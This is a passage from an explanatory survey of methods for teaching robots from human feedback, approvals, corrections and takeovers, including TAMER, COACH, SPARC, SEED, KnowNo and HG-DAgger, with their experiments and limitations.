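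In Tetris, programs trained on human feedback with TAMER improved faster at first than several programs that learned from the score alone, but their best performance was much lower. The TAMER programs cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game, when the score-based programs cleared none. After 3,000 games, the best of the score-based programs cleared more than 500,000 lines per game.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), moved TAMER onto Nexi, a wheeled robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still, and its program received only the distance and direction of an object that the trainer could move. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and one for −1. To predict the feedback for an action, the program averaged the feedback the same action had received in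 similar positions. It also shrank predictions towards zero when those positions were not very similar, so that a few early −1s wouldn't make the robot avoid an action altogether.

Nexi learned five behaviours, including going up to the object, stopping at conversational distance from it and turning away from it. Going up to the object took 27 minutes of active training, and the other four took between 5 and 10 minutes each. The experiment was designed so that only the reward and the way the trainer moved the object differed between behaviours. Knox did all the training himself, so the times don't show how quickly a member of the public could train the robot.

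Nearly all of the failed sessions went wrong because the trainer was judging something other than what the program had recorded. Nexi took a moment to start moving after the program chose an action, so the program could apply feedback to the wrong action. Most often, the object moved out of range of the tracking cameras, and the program went on using its last known position while the trainer judged the robot by where the object really was. After Knox and colleagues added an alarm for this, the remaining four behaviours succeeded one after another. In the pan example, the supervisor can't see behind the kettle, but a robot's blind spot can spoil the feedback just as well.

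Knox and colleagues were also working on ways to give feedback about a robot's intended actions, so that a person could reject a harmful one before it happened. SPARC, a later method, builds a robot's training around such proposals. TAMER's short horizon leaves the supervisor to micromanage, because the robot can't work backwards from a goal and must be taught what to do in each kind of situation. The short horizon may also have a benefit, because a robot that ignores future judgements has less reason to influence them.

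### Judging against the robot's usual behaviour

TAMER's predictions make sense only if people judge the same action in the same state the same way throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with another cartoon dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants had to teach it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing the green ones. The researchers fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. They varied how it behaved on the first two runs, and on the third it always took a safe but slow detour.

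The researchers looked at how people judged the first step of that third run, on a scale from −50 to +50:

| First two runs | Third run | Average feedback on its first step |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the green squares | Safe detour | +9.8 |
| Safe detour | Safe detour | −18.3 |
| Shortest safe route | Safe detour | −10.8 |

People who had seen worse behaviour praised the same step that everyone else criticised. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a robot improves. Fatigue could explain that drop, but not a switch between praise and criticism.

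MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people's feedback behaves roughly like an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the robot usually does. The match is imperfect because, in their experiment, people scolded a dog that repeated its usual detour, even though its advantage was zero. They scolded it slightly more than a dog that had got worse, though that difference could be chance. People seem to compare the dog's behaviour with both its past behaviour and the ideal route.

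Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), takes the feedback $f$ as an advantage and uses it to adjust the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy $\pi$, and $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)$ is the direction in which to change them to make action $a$ more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and stronger feedback moves it further. The robot seldom tries rare actions, so the formula divides by the action's probability to give each judgement of them more weight.

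When the arm lowers the pan onto the slab 60% of the time and onto the wood 40% of the time, the advantage of choosing the slab is 0.4. For the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number per action and $\alpha = 1$, feedback of 0.4 raises the probability of choosing the slab from 60% to about 67%. Once the robot chooses the slab 95% of the time, the advantage has shrunk to 0.05, and feedback of that size barely changes the policy. The supervisor can therefore praise the robot less as it improves without undoing what it has learned.

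COACH belongs to a standard family called actor-critic algorithms. Usually, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, learns to estimate how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, which is called its advantage. In COACH, the person replaces the critic. If the person's feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy will settle at a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. But the person would need to know the robot's policy to give exact advantages, and in practice has to guess it from watching the robot.

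This reading also lets a supervisor teach in stages. If a robot usually drops the pan on the floor, the supervisor can praise it for using the wooden worktop, then scold it for the same action once it has learned to do that. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the advantage of a second-best action goes from positive to negative as the policy improves. A TAMER robot would treat the praise and the scolding as conflicting evidence about a single, fixed value for using the worktop.

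### COACH on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used its camera images to choose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. That is too fast for a person to judge single actions, so the program linked each button press to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also kept an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions, each fading by a factor $\lambda$ at every step.

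The trainer could choose between two rates of fading. Ordinary praise and criticism, worth +1 and −1, used $\lambda = 0.95$, at which an action loses half its weight in about 0.45 seconds. A special button worth +4 used $\lambda = 0.9999$, at which the same loss takes almost four minutes. Pressing it strengthened more or less everything the robot had just done. This made it easier to reward a long sequence, but it also strengthened any near miss along the way.

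The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away from it. For the other two, the trainer combined skills. To get the robot to drive to an orange-topped cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball as a lure, as animal trainers do, to lead the robot to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. Afterwards, the robot would go to the cylinder without the ball.

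With TAMER, the TurtleBot learned only the three simple behaviours, and it tended to forget old lessons when it learned new ones. In a test designed to show why, the researchers used many rapid presses to teach it to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were in view, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once, it drove forward.

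Suppose TAMER's model predicts 10 for staying still, because of many rapid presses, and 4 for driving forward. A single press worth 1 is far below 10, so the model lowers its estimate for staying still. Once that estimate falls below 4, the robot drives forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive number makes the action more likely.

This is good evidence that the two readings can lead to different behaviour on a real robot, and weaker evidence that COACH is better for ordinary users. The trainer was one of its developers and deliberately used techniques that suit it, and the researchers describe the results as qualitative. They also ran a controlled comparison in a small simulated grid, with a computer in place of the supervisor. It included Q-learning, a standard method that adds up discounted reward:

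| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for the goal, penalties for bad squares | Learned well | Could fail | Did poorly without a trace, reasonably with one |
| Praise for every correct step | Failed, going round in loops | Did slightly better than COACH | Did well |
| The advantage over current behaviour | Mostly struggled | Never improved in 29% of runs | Did best |

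Each method did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, so the choice between them depends on which kind supervisors give. TAMER's failures in the last row may also be partly due to the simplified version used in the test. As printed, that version adds each judgement to its estimate, whereas the original moves the estimate towards the judgement.

### Counting judgements as evidence

Griffith and colleagues treat "good" as a claim that the action was right, made by a supervisor who is sometimes wrong. Their approach is called policy shaping, and their algorithm is called Advise. It needs one number for the supervisor's consistency, $C$, which is the probability that a judgement is correct.

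Suppose an action has received some approvals and some disapprovals. If the action really is right, each approval has probability $C$ and each disapproval has probability $1-C$. If it is wrong, the two swap over. Starting from even odds and applying Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on evidence, most of the terms cancel. All that matters is $d$, the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals:

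$$P(\text{action is right}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}$$

Suppose an action has received two more approvals than disapprovals, so $d = 2$. It doesn't matter whether the supervisor gave two approvals and no disapprovals or twelve approvals and ten disapprovals. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability that the action is right is $0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01)$, or 0.99. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, it is $0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16)$, or 0.69. If the supervisor is right only half the time ($C = 0.5$), the judgements carry no information, and the probability is 0.5 however many there are.

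To calculate the policy, Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has only one right action, so approval of one option counts against the others. Suppose $C = 0.8$, and the net approvals are 2 for the slab, −1 for the wood and 0 for the back of the hob, which nobody has judged. The probabilities are then 93% for the slab, 1% for the wood and 6% for the hob. If the back of the hob is also safe, as in the earlier table, the assumption has nearly ruled it out without any evidence against it.

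Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the ones the robot has learned from its own experience, and rescales the results. Suppose experience gives the wood a probability of 70% and the slab 30%, and the slab has two net approvals. The slab's probability rises to 97% with the 90% supervisor, but only to 49% with the 60% supervisor, which leaves the robot undecided. The supervisor's influence depends on how reliable their judgements are, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many points a "good" is worth.

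The tests used the same two games, with feedback from a program that could identify the right action and gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. With perfect feedback after every action, Advise clearly beat three methods that first convert approval into points. When feedback came half the time and was right 80% of the time, Advise still did best in Frogger, but in Pac-Man a method that adds bonus points to approved actions did better. Griffith and colleagues then tried a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 states, without changing any method's settings. Advise still helped, but the older methods made almost no difference, and the researchers say those methods would need retuning by hand.

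The program also tolerated some error in $C$. When the true value was 0.8 and the program assumed 0.55, the feedback had little effect and the program learned at about its normal speed. Assuming perfect feedback sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that it can lead to a bad policy, especially when feedback is rare.

None of these tests involved a real person or a robot. Advise's most questionable assumption is that a supervisor's mistakes are independent, as if the supervisor knew the right answer but occasionally hit the wrong button. If mistakes are independent, repetition helps. Ten net approvals from a supervisor who is right 60% of the time give a 98% probability that the approved action is right. But the pan's supervisor misses the towel behind the kettle every time, for the same reason. If a spot looks clear on the screen but has a towel hidden there, ten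 approvals of it provide hardly more information than one, yet the formula still gives a probability close to certainty.

### Deep networks and current robots

These methods all began with small models. Nexi's program used two measurements, and researchers built the TurtleBot's image features by hand. In 2018, Garrett Warnell and colleagues published Deep TAMER, which uses a deep neural network to predict a person's judgement from raw screen images. So that the network could learn from little feedback, they first trained part of it to compress and reconstruct images, which needs no human input, and reused each judgement many times. After 15 minutes of feedback, the program played the Atari game Bowling better than people did.

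Dilip Arumugam and colleagues did the same for COACH in 2019. Deep COACH learned simple tasks in the three-dimensional game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. It also reused stored judgements, which is more awkward for COACH than for TAMER. If "good" means "better than usual", an old "good" means better than what the robot usually did at the time. For example, a robot that kept dropping a pan on the floor might be praised for putting it on the worktop. Replaying that praise after the robot has learned to put the pan somewhere better would teach it to go back to using the worktop.

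Current systems keep parts of these ideas, but they seldom ask a person to press a button throughout a task. RECAP, which trains a vision-language-action model to fold laundry and make espresso, uses the advantage, the central quantity in COACH. But it gets the advantage from a network that learns to predict how runs turn out, so the critic is again part of the program. Because this estimate comes from recorded results, it doesn't depend on a supervisor's changing standards, but it can miss anything those results leave out, such as a scorched worktop after a run marked as a success.

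Xia and colleagues' method keeps TAMER's idea that a human reaction refers to the recent past. It marks the half second before a takeover as bad, and that interval is well within the range of TAMER's assumed delay. But TAMER's window was meant to allow for reaction time, whereas an operator may have watched a problem develop for several seconds before taking over.

Najar and Chetouani place TAMER, COACH and Advise among methods for shaping a robot with advice. Later work has largely dropped Advise's estimate of the supervisor's reliability, $C$. The program for the humanoid shop robot, for example, labels every human correction as positive, which amounts to setting $C$ to 1. The use of takeovers has also moved the field back towards demonstration, so it relies more on supervisors who can both do the task and judge it.

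## How can a robot learn a task plan from accepted and rejected proposals?

A supervisor who reads a task plan before the robot moves has more time to think than one who presses a button while watching the arm move. But a verdict on a whole plan is hard to learn from. Suppose the robot proposes six steps for the hot pan: switch off the hob, move the kettle, grip the pan, lift it, carry it along the worktop and set it on the slab. The supervisor rejects the plan because the pan would pass over a plastic bottle on the worktop. The program stores a −1 for the whole plan, so it can't tell that carrying the pan was the only bad step.

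If each step in a six-step plan has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, an accurate supervisor rejects 47% of plans. After a rejection, the chance that any particular step was wrong rises only from 10% to 21%. An acceptance is more useful because it shows that all six steps were right.

With enough plans, a program could find the bad step by comparing them, since people would keep rejecting plans with that route while accepting others. Robots rarely get that many judgements. Some faults also don't come from any single step. A one-armed robot that grips the pan before it moves the kettle has no free hand for the kettle, although both steps are fine in the other order.

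The supervisor could instead judge each step, or correct the plan:

| What the supervisor does | What the program learns from an objection | What it costs the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the whole plan | Something in it is wrong | One decision, after reading six steps |
| Judges each step | This step is wrong in this situation | Up to six decisions, spread over the whole job |
| Corrects the plan | What to do instead | Knowing a better step and having a way to enter it |

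The extra information in a correction can speed up learning on a real robot. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a review, describes an experiment in which Suay and Chernova had a person teach a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to sort objects. The robot learned faster and explored fewer situations when the person could guide its next action as well as reward its last one.

If the supervisor corrects a plan by inserting "move the bottle" and leaves the other six steps unchanged, it is unclear whether the program should treat those six steps as approved.

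### Correct the robot or let it carry on

Emmanuel Senft and colleagues built a method around that decision and called it SPARC, for Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies. The robot shows which action it is about to take. The supervisor can replace that action, or do nothing and let the robot go ahead after a short delay. The supervisor doesn't have to give scores, because the robot only carries out actions that the supervisor chose or let pass. In *SPARC*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2016) gave a reward of 0.5 to each action the supervisor chose and 0.25 to each one the supervisor let pass.

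They tested the method in Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated kitchen that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal designed for earlier work on teachable robots. A virtual robot moves between a shelf, a table and an oven to bake a cake, using flour, eggs, a bowl, a spoon and a tray. The kitchen has more than 10,000 possible states, and the shortest route to a cake takes 28 actions. Many wrong actions, such as putting the spoon in the oven, end the attempt. The researchers measured progress by six key steps: putting the bowl on the table, adding one ingredient, adding the other, mixing them, pouring the batter into the tray and putting the tray in the oven.

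A fuller report, *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017), gives the algorithm. The robot picks the action with the highest value in its current state and looks at the object or place involved. The program waits two seconds for a correction. Then the robot acts, and the program updates the value of whatever action it took:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

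Here $r$ is 0.5 or 0.25. The update resembles Q-learning, except that it takes the maximum over actions in the same state instead of the next one. Unlike in ordinary Q-learning, value therefore doesn't flow back from later steps to earlier ones. Senft and colleagues chose this so that anything the robot learned would come from its teacher. It also avoids the credit assignment problem, because the teacher judges each step separately.

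A correction raises the value of the new action but does not lower the value of the rejected one. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, $\gamma$ is 0, and all values start at zero. If a supervisor fails to react to the same wrong suggestion five times, its value rises to 0.17. The first correction gives the right action a value of only 0.10, so the robot makes the wrong suggestion again. A second correction raises the right action's value to 0.18, and the robot then suggests it instead.

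In the 2016 study, 40 people each taught the robot for up to 25 minutes. Half used SPARC. The other half used a method modelled on Thomaz and Breazeal's, in which the teacher scores the robot's last action with a slider and can click on an object to draw the robot's attention to it. Afterwards the robot tried to bake the cake alone. The medians were:

| | Scores and guidance | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
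| Key steps the robot had learned, out of 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Failures during teaching | 9 | 3 |
| Teaching time in minutes | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| Inputs from the teacher | 248 | 141 |

The difference is large, but some of it may come from the set-up. A method based on scores normally relies on passing value back from later steps to earlier ones, which the shared update rule prevented. The scoring method also did much better in Thomaz and Breazeal's original study, where 12 of 13 people taught the task successfully, compared with 12.5% here. Senft and colleagues point out that their participants knew less about machine learning, and that many did not reward correct actions consistently. SPARC's teachers also told the robot the correct action whenever they stepped in, so the study compares commands with scores more than two ways of using approval.

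All 40 people used both methods, three times each. By their last session with SPARC, more than half were teaching the whole task without a failure. One of the developers, following the best possible strategy, needed 36 seconds with SPARC and four and a half minutes with scores, and the scored robot still failed about three times per session. Thirty-eight people preferred SPARC, and half of all participants gave control as a reason for their preference. Ten thought the scored robot was more natural to teach, and one of them said this was because it was hard to control.

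Senft and colleagues admit that silence may mean the supervisor was slow or did not want to interact. They argue that counting silence as approval can still work, since the supervisor can correct what happens next. However, the 2017 report describes how the program reinforces a bad suggestion if the supervisor misses it. Two such mistakes can undo each other, so that the robot moves left, then right, then left again until someone intervenes.

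### A robot tutor in a school

Children are less predictable than a simulated kitchen, where the cake has a correct recipe and an action always gets the same response. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) used SPARC in schools, where a robot helped children aged 8 to 10 with a game about food chains. The children moved animals around a touchscreen to feed them and keep them alive. The robot could encourage or congratulate a child, repeat the rules, draw attention to an animal, or move an animal towards something it could eat. Its program chose among 655 possible actions using 210 measurements, such as the distances between animals.

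The robot started with no policy. A woman who did not know how the learning worked supervised it from a tablet while it played with 25 children. At first she chose all its actions. Once the program had some examples, it began to suggest actions, and the robot carried out each suggestion after a short delay unless she cancelled it. Another 25 children then played with the robot while it acted alone on what it had learned. A third group of 25 played with a robot that only gave instructions at the start.

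When acting alone, the robot closely matched its supervisor's timing. For example, after an animal ate, it waited about as long as she had before congratulating the child. It also avoided the two kinds of action she had hardly used, but it used four of the other five at different rates than she had. The program learned by storing examples and looking up similar ones, and the researchers suspect that it reused a few examples too often. Senft (2018) reports in *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* that the supervised and the autonomous robot both improved measures of play by 10 to 30% compared with the passive robot.

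The robot learned to behave much as its supervisor would have allowed after about an hour and a half of teaching, but this behaviour made no measurable difference to how much the children learned. On a scale where 0 means no improvement between tests, they averaged 0.11 with the supervised robot, 0.14 with the autonomous one and 0.12 with the passive one. Only one person supervised the robot, and another might have taught it more or less successfully. *LEADOR*, a later account of how the researchers designed the study, says they involved no outside teachers in the design.

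*From Evaluating to Teaching*, by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, describes the supervisor's experience. The robot had 655 possible actions, too many to give each one a button, so the program inferred the action she wanted from how she moved things on a picture of the game. She also had to mark which features of the situation had guided each choice, which let the program learn from fewer examples. She reported making a few mistakes. A button let her delete the resulting data, but the robot couldn't apologise or otherwise make amends to the child, because the researchers had assumed that her choices would always be right. She wrote during the study that she needed to trust the robot more, and by the last sessions she had begun to, though never completely.

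### Judging a skill before the robot uses it

Senft and colleagues note that a million judgements would take more than 250 hours, even at one a second. People need to give fewer judgements if each one covers more of the task. In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues (2023) gave a robot arm ready-made skills, such as picking, placing and pushing, and had people judge which skill it chose and where it planned to use it. One use of a skill replaces about 100 low-level commands.

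The SEED method shows the supervisor a camera picture of the workspace with a red dot where the robot plans to act. If the robot plans to pick up a broom but the dot is too far from the handle, the supervisor presses "bad" and the program proposes something else. The arm carries out a proposal only if the supervisor judges it good. In the earliest stage of training, the supervisor can judge proposals without the arm moving, until the robot's choices look reliable.

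The program trains three kinds of network. The first predicts how a skill used at a given place will be judged, as TAMER does for simple actions. The second chooses the skill, and the third, with a separate network for each skill, chooses the place. The second and third are trained to favour the choices that the first predicts will be judged best. Each judgement covers skill and place together, so a small credit assignment problem remains. "Bad" may mean that picking up the broom was the wrong idea, or only that the dot was a few centimetres off.

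A rejected proposal has no physical effect, so the next one starts from the same situation. This lets the program collect several good and several bad actions before anything on the table has changed, whereas the supervisor of a moving robot can almost never judge both kinds from the same starting point.

Most early proposals are bad, so Hiranaka and colleagues also train on equal numbers of good and bad examples. As with the balanced datasets that Rho and Lee analyse, this makes every proposal look more acceptable than it is. The same proposal should still rank highest, and SEED needs only that to choose an action, but an engineer could not read the prediction for a proposal as the probability that the supervisor would accept it.

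A real robot arm learned three jobs this way: sweeping a toy into a dustpan, putting a toy in a drawer and closing it, and cooking a sausage and placing it in a bun. TAMER, in which people judge low-level commands, completed none of them with the same number of human judgements. Each job had one trainer, who taught it to the robot twice and did much better the second time. The trainers seem to have improved with practice, so someone new to the method might need more judgements.

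The researchers also counted safety violations, which they defined as events that made someone press the emergency stop because of damage, or reset the task by hand. They compared SEED with TAMER and with MAPLE-aff, which uses the same kind of skills but learns from an automatic reward. The table gives violations as a share of decisions:

| Job | TAMER | MAPLE-aff | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 0.25% | 8.50% | 1.11% |
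| Putting the toy away | 0.26% | 1.19% | 0.40% |
| Cooking | 0.49% | 3.54% | 0.51% |

TAMER's violation rate per decision looks best only because each of its decisions is a single low-level command. In the sweeping task, it had a violation about every 400 commands, which is roughly the length of four skills, while SEED had one about every 90 skills. MAPLE-aff is a closer comparison, and SEED's rate was three to eight times lower than MAPLE-aff's. SEED's rate may still be understated, because its decisions appear to include rejected proposals, which can't cause a violation because the arm never moves. If so, the rate among approved actions would be higher. The supervisor judged each proposal from a dot on a picture, which evidently did not catch everything that could go wrong in the movement that followed.

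### Teaching a long job in small lessons

Some jobs are awkward to teach one action at a time because the right action depends on what the robot has already done. If a robot should patrol between the table and the fridge, a step towards the fridge is right only if the robot has visited the table more recently than the fridge. A program that predicts approval from the robot's position alone would therefore receive conflicting feedback about the same step.

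Guan Wang, one of the developers of COACH, had people teach such jobs by building on simpler ones, the way dog trainers teach tricks. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), the robot represents each job as a logical formula made from words like "eventually", "always" and "until". It begins a lesson with a list of formulas the teacher might have in mind. Because it already has a map of the room, it can work out which moves would be right for each formula.

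Suppose the list contains "reach the slab" and "reach the slab without crossing the wood". The robot takes the short route across the wood, and the teacher says "bad". Only the first formula allows that move, so it gets a strike. At each step, the robot chooses a move that about half of the leading formulas allow, which makes the teacher's answer as informative as possible. When the lesson ends, the robot keeps the formula with the fewest strikes, so a single mistaken judgement doesn't permanently rule out the right one.

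Each lesson then builds on what the robot has already learned. To teach the patrol, a person can first teach "go to the table", then "go to the fridge", then "go to the table and then the fridge", and finally "keep doing that". The program uses a fixed set of templates to combine learned formulas into new candidates, so each lesson starts with a manageable list. But the teacher has to divide the job sensibly. In one run, a person taught the robot to reach the table and the charger, then moved straight to a job that involved the chair and avoiding the table. The lesson failed because the correct formula was not on the list.

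In the main test, 20 people recruited online taught a simulated robot in a room of 25 squares, each working on three of five complex jobs. Of their 14,505 judgements, 4,739 (32.7%) were wrong when checked against the formulas. Even so, for each job, more than 60% of people trained a robot whose moves matched the intended ones at least 90% of the time. In a separate simulation with computer-generated feedback, TAMER and COACH could not learn any of the five jobs, even though Wang had added which objects the robot had visited to their description of the state.

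Strikes protect against scattered mistakes, but they don't help when people misunderstand a task in the same way. In an earlier test with simpler tasks, one task was to start at the fridge and stay there. When the robot began somewhere else, some people praised it for approaching the fridge, and the program learned the wrong task. Advise has the same problem because its formula also assumes that a supervisor's errors are independent.

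A robot that had learned where to go but not what to avoid could also meet the 90% mark and count as a success. On Wang's measure, "reach the charger without touching the table" and "reach the charger" have a similarity of 0.98, because they require nearly the same moves from every square.

### Asking when unsure

A language model can propose a plan for the pan without any lessons, because its training text includes many descriptions of kitchens. It can also propose a bad plan with high confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot should ask which bowl to use, but it would be useless if it asked about everything, so the paper's method, KnowNo, decides when it should ask.

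The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right, and the probability it gives each letter is taken as its confidence in that step. The researchers use letters because a long sentence tends to get a lower probability than a short one, regardless of meaning.

These confidences may be badly off, so KnowNo corrects for them with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off from past cases. Suppose engineers have nine past scenarios for which they know the right step. The planner's confidence in the right step was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. They want the robot to succeed at least 80% of the time. They add one to the number of scenarios, multiply by 0.8 to get 8, and use the eighth-highest confidence, 0.30, as the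 cut-off. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : \hat f(x,y) \ge 0.30\,\}$$

Here $\hat f(x,y)$ is the planner's confidence in option $y$ in scenario $x$. If the planner gives 0.85 to the slab, no other option can reach the cut-off, and the robot goes ahead. If it gives 0.55 to the slab and 0.33 to the cold ring at the back of the hob, both reach the cut-off, and the robot asks the person to choose.

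The 80% follows from ranking the scenarios by the planner's confidence in the right step. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine old ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all ten. Its right step misses the cut-off only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10. In the other 80% of cases, the right step is in the set, and the robot either takes it without asking or offers it to a person, who picks it. In general, with $N$ old scenarios and a permitted failure rate $\epsilon$, the cut-off is the confidence in position $(N+1)(1-\epsilon)$, rounded up.

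That figure is an average over all the sets of nine the engineers might have collected. With one particular set, there is about a 1 in 10 chance that the true rate is below 63%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 scenarios and set the cut-off so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the set they drew.

If each step of a six-step plan had an 85% chance of keeping the right option, and the steps were independent, all six would do so only about 38% of the time. KnowNo instead scores each past plan by the lowest confidence given to any of its right steps, and sets the cut-off from those scores. The guarantee then covers the whole plan, and the robot can apply the same cut-off at each step without knowing what the later steps will look like.

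With a weak language model, the robot still meets the guarantee by asking more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E, and the planner using it still met its 85% target but asked in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model, PaLM-2L.

On real robots, KnowNo worked about as designed. One arm had to sort toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. But it needed help at least once in 92% of those trials, so the person could rarely leave. With a simpler rule, which adds up confidences without the statistical correction, the arm succeeded about as often but asked for help in every trial.

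The guarantee covers the choice of step but not what the arm then does. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with a target of 85% reached an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the planner mentions every relevant object and that the person answers correctly. If the towel behind the kettle is missing from both the text and the camera picture, the supervisor may choose that spot, and KnowNo will count the choice as correct.

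### Does the answer outlast the plan?

KnowNo works without retraining the language model. When the supervisor chooses the slab rather than the hob, that answer settles only the current step, and the planner is just as uncertain the next day. A planner can also seem to have learned because the earlier answer is still in its input text. Clearing that text and repeating the task would show whether the planner has retained anything.

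By that test, SPARC, SEED and Wang's method all learn, since each changes stored values, network weights or a list of known tasks. None of them uses a language model as its planner. RECAP and the humanoid shop robot also keep what they learn from people, but they learn from movements, such as takeovers, rather than from edits to a written plan.

*Introspective Planning* (2024) gives a language-model planner a knowledge base that could hold such lessons. The system fills it with examples that include reasoning about what is uncertain in a task and which actions are feasible. When a new instruction arrives, the planner retrieves the most relevant examples and uses them to reason about the task. It can also use conformal prediction to narrow the options, and if several remain, it asks the person. If engineers added each supervisor's corrections to the knowledge base, the planner could retrieve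 "not over the plastic bottle" the next time it had to move a pan, without retraining.

Learning from the answers would undermine KnowNo's guarantee, however, because the cut-off was calculated from the planner's confidences before that learning. Suppose engineers train the planner on the nine scenarios above until it gives the right step a confidence of at least 0.95 in all of them. A new cut-off calculated from the same nine would be 0.95 or higher. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the planner might give the right step only 0.80, and the set would leave it out. The ranking argument no longer works, because the planner has been trained on nine of the ten scenarios.

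Keeping the old cut-off of 0.30 would not help either. Training can raise a planner's confidence more than its accuracy. If the planner now gives 0.96 to one option in nearly every scenario, no other option can reach 0.30 in those scenarios, so the robot almost never asks for help, even when it is wrong. A growing knowledge base would have a similar effect, since the planner's confidence depends on the examples it retrieves.

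The remedy is to calibrate again after each round of learning, using new scenarios that the planner has not trained on. The answers the robot collects at work are a poor substitute because it asks only when it is unsure, so they leave out the cases in which it was confident and wrong. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could gather calibration data at home by having its user state what they wanted in each scenario. Labelling 400 scenarios took the researchers about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for plans with several steps. A robot that retrained weekly would need that much of somebody's time each week to keep the same guarantee.

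## What does a robot learn from being stopped or left alone?

Once the arm is carrying the hot pan, the supervisor has no plan to read and little time to think. They can leave the arm alone or take the controls. A takeover rejects what the arm was doing and demonstrates what to do instead. Methods differ in whether they use the person's movements, the moment the person stepped in, or both, and in which moments of the run they label.

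### Copying the rescue

When a policy has only copied smooth expert runs, a small error tends to take the robot into a situation that no expert got into. The policy has nothing to copy there, so its next error is larger. DAgger, a method from 2011, deals with this by letting the learner drive and collecting the expert's commands in whatever situations the learner reaches. At each step, the program tosses a weighted coin to decide whether the car obeys the learner or the expert. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that people drive badly under this arrangement because a car that obeys only some of their steering feels as if its controls lag.

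In HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated"), the driver decides who is in control. The car drives until the driver thinks it has entered an unsafe situation. The driver then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The program keeps only what the driver did while in control:

$$D = \{(o_t, a_t^{H}) : \text{the driver is in control at time } t\}$$

Here $o_t$ is the car's sensor readings and $a_t^{H}$ is the driver's command. The program throws away everything the car did by itself, including the mistake that led to the takeover. It keeps the sensor readings rather than what the driver saw, so if the driver swerved around something the sensors missed, the policy has to learn a swerve that nothing in the sensor readings explains.

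Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All the policies they compared started from 10,000 examples of human driving, and most then received 2,000 more in each of five rounds. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while a policy that only copied ordinary driving had one collision and left the road six times. The test covered five arrangements of obstacles, and they treat it only as a reason for further trials.

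Kelly and colleagues also used the timing of takeovers to set a warning level for risky situations. Their policy consisted of several networks, and the program recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the driver stepped in. The average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers became the warning level. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times higher when the car started above that level than when it started below it. So the timing of takeovers did carry information about danger, although HG-DAgger uses it only to flag risky situations and not to train the policy. They add that the method is unsuitable where the person can't quickly spot and react to danger.

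### Penalising what came before

Suppose a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting into that position. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that a robot should learn from a person's decision to intervene instead of from what the person does after taking over. They give a reward of −1 for the robot's last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step, then apply ordinary reinforcement learning.

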